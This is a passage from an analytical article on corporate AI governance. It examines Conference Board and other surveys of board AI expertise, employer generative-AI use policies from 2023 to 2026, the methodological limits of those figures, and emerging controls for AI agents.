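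Boards were learning about AI mainly through discussion at ordinary meetings (67 per cent), expert or management briefings (49 per cent) and outside advisers (42 per cent). Few were recruiting specialists. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while the share with technology expertise in general rose from 20 to 51 per cent.

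The Conference Board has been inconsistent about whether scarce AI expertise on boards is a problem. Its press release presented the scarcity as part of a gap in boards' preparedness. Less than two weeks later, Odland argued in the podcast that appointing one expert for every subject had already failed and that the whole board should learn enough to govern AI together. Jones agreed. Their view is closer to the nine steps, and on that view the 23 per cent figure for high literacy is more worrying than the 2.7 per cent for specialists.

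Directors seem divided over the importance of expertise. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 US directors identified AI as the leading capability challenge for boards. Among directors who wanted to replace a colleague, 39 per cent cited insufficient expertise, up from 21 per cent in 2025. Yet only 27 per cent of directors considered specialised expertise very important in their next recruit, compared with 81 per cent for fit with the board's culture.

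### Recommendations since 2025

The public recommendations from the April report are brief. In the press release, Brian Campbell, who leads the Governance & Sustainability Center, called for clearer accountability, stronger controls and adaptable oversight. Jones was more concrete in the podcast. He advised companies to identify the AI risks that matter most to them and build controls around those, because an endless list on a heat map isn't useful. Directors should know where the company uses AI and plans to use it, which decisions it influences, and what warning signs to watch for. They should also be able to ask management uncomfortable questions. A board could make this a standing agenda item without technical training.

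A December 2025 study from another part of The Conference Board called for changes in strategy, culture, governance and operating models, BenefitsPRO reported. That call is so broad that almost any reorganisation would satisfy it. More than half of the leaders surveyed thought their company's redesign of work around AI was too weakly linked to its business strategy. Another finding is directly relevant to the cross-functional team. Some companies brought in human resources only for training or to plan the adoption of AI, after others had decided on strategy and job design. Washington had wanted human resources involved from the start.

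*AI is changing leadership faster than organisations are adapting* (Gibson, October 2026) drew on a survey of 775 leaders in several countries and 20 interviews. Leaders described the ownership of AI-related leadership decisions as inconsistent or unclear in 37 per cent of cases. Clear ownership or formal governance was more common where AI was highly integrated into work (85 per cent) than where companies were still exploring it (26 per cent). Good governance may help companies adopt AI, heavy use may force them to settle who is in charge, or larger and better-funded companies may be more likely to have both.

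The recommendations Gibson listed are more practical than most of the earlier advice. They are for companies to define who owns decisions about AI and who remains accountable for its output, and to set aside time for review. Setting aside time addresses a weakness in many use policies. An employee who must check every figure in a summary will probably skip the check if their manager expects the work in half the time.

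### AI agents

The 2023 guidance mainly covered tools that produce something for a person to read. AI agents can also act on company systems, for instance by sending emails or changing records, with little or no supervision. The press release and Morrison's summary do not mention agents, but Jones discussed them at the end of the podcast. He said many governance leaders were very concerned about how to govern them, and that one emerging practice was perhaps to treat agents as a separate category, with different controls and different ways of keeping people involved. He did not name the controls.

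AI agents need different rules from chatbots. A company can tell an account manager to check a chatbot's summary of a contract before acting on it. But if an agent reads the contract and emails the customer a new price, the manager may have no chance to check anything. The company has to set limits beforehand by restricting what the agent can access, requiring approval for certain actions and naming someone who can stop it.

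Executives wanted similar measures in a survey commissioned in September 2026 by IBM, which sells AI agents and tools for governing them. The survey covered 3,221 executives at large companies in eight European and Middle Eastern countries, and 최 (2026) reported the results in *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* for the South Korean news site iNews24. When asked what they needed to prepare for agents, 32 per cent chose standards for human intervention, 30 per cent chose real-time monitoring and audit records, and 29 per cent chose the authority to halt agents immediately across the company. Only 37 per cent said their current governance could expand as their use of agents grew.

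The same survey suggests that formal structures don't settle who is accountable. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when respondents were asked who should answer for an agent's harmful mistake, the most common choice, the chief information or technology officer, had the support of only 17 per cent.

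## How many employers had a policy

The Conference Board's main figure for how many employers had a generative AI use policy comes from a summer 2023 survey of employees, in which 26 per cent said their organisation had one. In its press release of 13 September 2023, The Conference Board wrote that "some three-quarters of companies" lacked an established, clearly communicated AI policy. That claim goes beyond the data, because the survey counted employees, not companies.

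### What employees reported in 2023

The Conference Board polled nearly 1,100 US employees, mostly office workers, between 26 July and 13 August. Of these, 56 per cent used generative AI for work: 9 per cent daily, 17 per cent weekly, 5 per cent monthly and 25 per cent occasionally. The other 44 per cent had never used it.

Workers mostly used generative AI for text. They drafted written content (68 per cent), brainstormed (60 per cent) and did background research (50 per cent). Far fewer analysed data or made forecasts (19 per cent), wrote or checked code (11 per cent) or worked with images (7 per cent). A policy written that summer therefore mainly needed rules on what staff could paste into a chatbot and who had to check its drafts.

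Checking mattered because 55 per cent thought the output was as good as an experienced or expert worker's. HR Dive, a trade news site, pointed out that employees who don't expect a tool to invent things may find it harder to catch false information. Staff also had good reasons to keep using the tools whether or not their employer had rules. Sixty-three per cent reported higher productivity, though only 7 per cent called the increase significant, and 4 per cent expected AI to replace part of their job in a way that harmed them.

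The answers about policy were:

| Does your organisation have a generative AI policy? | All respondents | Excluding "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 26% | 31% |
| One is under development | 23% | 28% |
| No | 34% | 41% |
| Don't know | 17% | – |

### Why "three-quarters of companies" goes too far

The three-quarters figure combines everyone who did not answer "yes": 34 per cent with no policy, 23 per cent with one under development and 17 per cent who did not know. The phrase "established, clearly communicated" partly justifies this, since a draft policy is not established and one that employees don't know about has not been clearly communicated. But some of those who did not know may have missed the announcement of an existing policy. The true share working under a policy could therefore be anywhere from 26 per cent, if none of them had one, to 43 per cent, if all of them did.

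Leaving out the respondents who didn't know whether their employer had a policy gives 26 out of 83, or about 31 per cent. This assumes that their employers were as likely as the others to have one. They may well have been less likely, since an employee is more likely to hear about a new policy than about the lack of one.

Estimating the share of companies with a policy from a survey of employees is a bigger problem. If one company has 10,000 staff and 99 others have 100 each, about half of employees in a survey would work under a policy whether only the large company had one or only the small companies did. But 99 per cent of companies would have no policy in the first case, and 1 per cent in the second. Large companies have legal departments and probably wrote policies sooner, so the share of companies without a policy may even have been higher than three-quarters.

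In its press release, The Conference Board does not describe how it chose its 1,100 respondents or say whether it weighted their answers. With a random sample of that size, the 26 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 23 to 29 per cent. That margin covers only chance variation in who was selected, and would not correct for a sample with, for example, too many people from large companies.

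Some evidence suggests that the sample was unusual. The release's title refers to a "majority of US workers" using generative AI. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* put the share of US employees who used any kind of AI in their role at least a few times a year at 21 per cent in 2023. By August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, the share had reached 53 per cent, still below The Conference Board's figure from three years earlier. The Conference Board's focus on office workers probably explains much of the difference, but it also means that the policy figures don't describe shops, factories or hospitals very well.

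Trade publications repeated the claim, sometimes in a stronger form. HR Dive reported that 26 per cent "of organizations" had a policy and that about a quarter of "surveyed organizations" were working on one, although The Conference Board had surveyed workers, not organisations. Legal Dive correctly gave the 26 per cent as a share of workers, but also wrote that three out of four companies lacked safeguards against risks such as inaccuracy and cyberattack. The survey's published results do not cover safeguards. A company could have a safeguard without a written policy, for example by blocking public chatbots on its network, as some of the data executives' companies did in May 2023.

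### Whether policies made staff more open

The survey also asked AI users whether their managers knew about it. Forty-six per cent said management was fully aware, 25 per cent said partially aware and 13 per cent said not aware. Full awareness was more common where there was a policy:

| Employer's policy | AI users who said managers were fully aware |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Under development | 53% |
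| In place | 56% |

Employees whose company was still drafting its policy (the middle row) were nearly as open about their use of AI as those whose company had one in place, even though they had no finished rules to follow. That is some reason to doubt that a policy is what makes people open. The Conference Board did not publish the size of each group. If AI users were spread across the groups in the same proportions as all respondents, about 140 of them worked for a company with a policy under development and 160 for one with a policy in place. With groups that small, the three-point gap between them could easily be chance, though the 16-point gap between "none" and "in place" probably isn't.

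Even a real gap could have other causes. Managers who know that their staff use chatbots have a reason to ask for a policy, so the awareness may come before the policy. Some companies may discuss new technology more openly, which would make them more likely to have a policy and their employees less likely to hide their use of AI. A strict policy may also persuade cautious employees to stop using AI, which removes them from the figures. All of these answers are also employees' guesses about what their managers know.

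Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*, a much larger Gallup study of 23,717 US employees surveyed in February 2026, has the same limitation. Where employers made AI tools available, 68 per cent of employees who strongly agreed that their organisation had clear AI policies used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. The gaps were wider for a manager's active support (78 against 44 per cent) and for tools that fit well with existing systems (88 against 55 per cent). Clear policies may help people use AI, or they may be more common at employers that support it in other ways.

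### The Conference Board's later figures

In September and October 2024, The Conference Board polled more than 80 heads of human resources. According to Workplace Journal's *HR leaders prioritise AI pilots over reskilling despite workforce risks*, 36 per cent (only about 30 people) were pushing for governance policies to reduce the risks of AI, while 62 per cent were running pilots and 21 per cent had started AI literacy programmes. The 36 per cent does not measure how many companies had a policy, because an HR chief whose company already had one would have no need to push for it. The figure could even fall as policies spread.

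In a survey of more than 250 HR leaders, reported in a press release of 31 March 2026, The Conference Board found that 60 per cent of organisations were at an early stage of AI adoption, mainly experimenting, while 11 per cent had integrated AI more fully. These figures do not show how many had a policy, because a company can experiment under very strict rules, as those that built sandboxes did in 2023, or use AI everywhere with no rules. The Conference Board advised HR chiefs to make sure that workers understand what AI skills the company expects of them, but its recommendations in the release did not include a use policy.

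#### Why 26 and 63 per cent are not a trend

In the April 2026 report, 63 per cent of companies had an AI framework or principles. The figure for 2023 was 26 per cent, but the two are not comparable enough to show that adoption more than doubled. The respondents in 2023 were employees, many of whom had no particular reason to know whether their employer had a policy, while those in 2026 were corporate leaders. The questions also differed, since only the 2023 figure is about a policy on generative AI.

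Suppose the packaging company announced a set of AI principles in early 2023 but never wrote any rules for staff. The account manager could truthfully have told a survey that summer that there was no policy, and the head of sustainability could truthfully tell another in 2026 that the company had principles. Their answers would suggest progress even though the company had done nothing in between. Adoption very probably did rise between the two surveys, but the 37-point difference doesn't measure by how much.

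### What other surveys found

Most of the outside figures come from firms that sell help with the problem. Legal Dive reported a 2023 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, and Corporate Compliance Insights' *News Roundup* (2024) reported one by the employment law firm Littler. The staffing company Adecco supplied the data in *The AI training gap* (Braun, 2025). The business advisory firm EisnerAmper hired the pollster YouGov for *Of Employees Who Use Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2025). Vistage, which coaches chief executives, asked them about their own companies. The pollster SurveyMonkey (2026), working with the broadcaster CNBC, produced the newest figure on policies. Gallup, another pollster, also sells workplace consulting.

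| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a policy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2023 (Legal Dive) | Those in a worldwide survey of 1,684 people whose organisations had adopted AI | Policies on employees' use of generative AI | 21% |
| Littler, 2024 (Corporate Compliance Insights) | More than 330 top US executives | Policies on generative AI | 44%, up from 10% in 2023 |
| Adecco, 2025 (Braun) | 2,000 people, apparently top executives | A clear policy on how employees should use AI | About a third |
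| Gallup, 2025 | US employees | General guidelines or formal policies | 30% |
| EisnerAmper, May–June 2025 | 1,017 US full-time desk workers with degrees who had used AI for work in the past year | A formal AI policy | 36% |
| Vistage, spring 2026 | Chief executives of small and medium-sized businesses | A comprehensive plan, or an informal or partial policy | 22% and 21% |
| SurveyMonkey, July 2026 | US workers | An official policy that makes AI optional, required or prohibited | 45% |

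The surveys for 2023 alone found 10, 21 and 26 per cent. Asking different people different questions can therefore produce a 16-point difference on its own, which is a good reason not to combine results from separate surveys. The loose agreement that Legal Dive saw between McKinsey's 21 per cent and The Conference Board's 26 may be partly luck, because McKinsey's figure leaves out everyone whose organisation had not adopted AI.

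Littler's results are the best evidence of growth, since the same firm asked about the same subject twice. The share of employers with a policy rose from 10 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2024. That is too large a rise to be sampling noise, although Corporate Compliance Insights does not describe who answered in 2023. Littler found that only 3 per cent of companies with a policy banned generative AI completely. Most executives (67 per cent) said their organisations concentrated on setting clear expectations and relied on employees to meet them, and 52 per cent said their organisations relied on employees to report violations.

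The two employee surveys from 2025 produced similar figures, but their methods differed in ways that have opposing effects on the results. Gallup counted general guidelines as well as formal policies, which raises its figure, but it also surveyed people in jobs where AI hardly comes up, which probably lowers it. EisnerAmper asked only about formal policies, surveyed only people who already used AI, and did not weight its results. In its survey, 22 per cent said their employer actively monitored their AI use. Even if all of them worked under a formal policy, nearly two in five of the people with a policy reported no monitoring.

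Gallup also found that 44 per cent of employees worked for an organisation that had begun integrating AI. Even if everyone who reported guidelines worked for one of these organisations, about a third of the employees there (14 of the 44 percentage points) knew of no guidelines.

#### The newest figures

In the SurveyMonkey poll, 55 per cent of workers said their employer had no official AI policy. Another 34 per cent said AI use was optional, 6 per cent said it was required and 5 per cent said it was prohibited. CIO Dive put the sample at 1,686 US workers and students. These answers show an employer's attitude to AI more than its rules, since "optional" could cover both a bank with ten pages of rules on customer data and a shop whose owner once told staff they could use AI.

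The four answers also add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for "don't know". Gallup's surveys suggest that this matters. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reported that in the second quarter of 2026, one in five employees were unsure whether their organisation had integrated AI tools. When Gallup added a "don't know" option to that question in 2025, it warned that later results were not directly comparable with earlier ones. Some of SurveyMonkey's 55 per cent might also have chosen "don't know" if they could. SurveyMonkey nevertheless headed the result "Most companies still don't have official AI policy", drawing a conclusion about companies from workers' answers, as The Conference Board had done.

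Gallup has the stronger method, because it recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the US population. However, its nearest 2026 figure is about strategy: in August, 26 per cent of employees thought their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. The match with The Conference Board's 26 per cent from 2023 is a coincidence. An employer can have a plan to put AI in every department without having a rule about customer contracts, or the reverse.

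Outright bans seem to be rare. The SurveyMonkey poll put them at 5 per cent, and Pew Research Center (2025) found that only 9 per cent of workers who did not use chatbots for work gave their employer's ban as a major reason. In the Pew survey, 36 per cent said they had no use for chatbots in their job.

Large companies are probably further ahead than these figures for workers suggest. Dunham (2026), in *Companies are scaling AI. Do employees know how to use it?*, reported a KPMG survey of 314 leaders at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Forty-nine per cent had defined high-risk uses in which AI agents may not make decisions on their own. Fifty-five per cent were developing guidelines for particular roles on working with agents, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. The companies "developing" guidelines may include some that have not finished any, a group that The Conference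 Board's 2023 survey counted separately.
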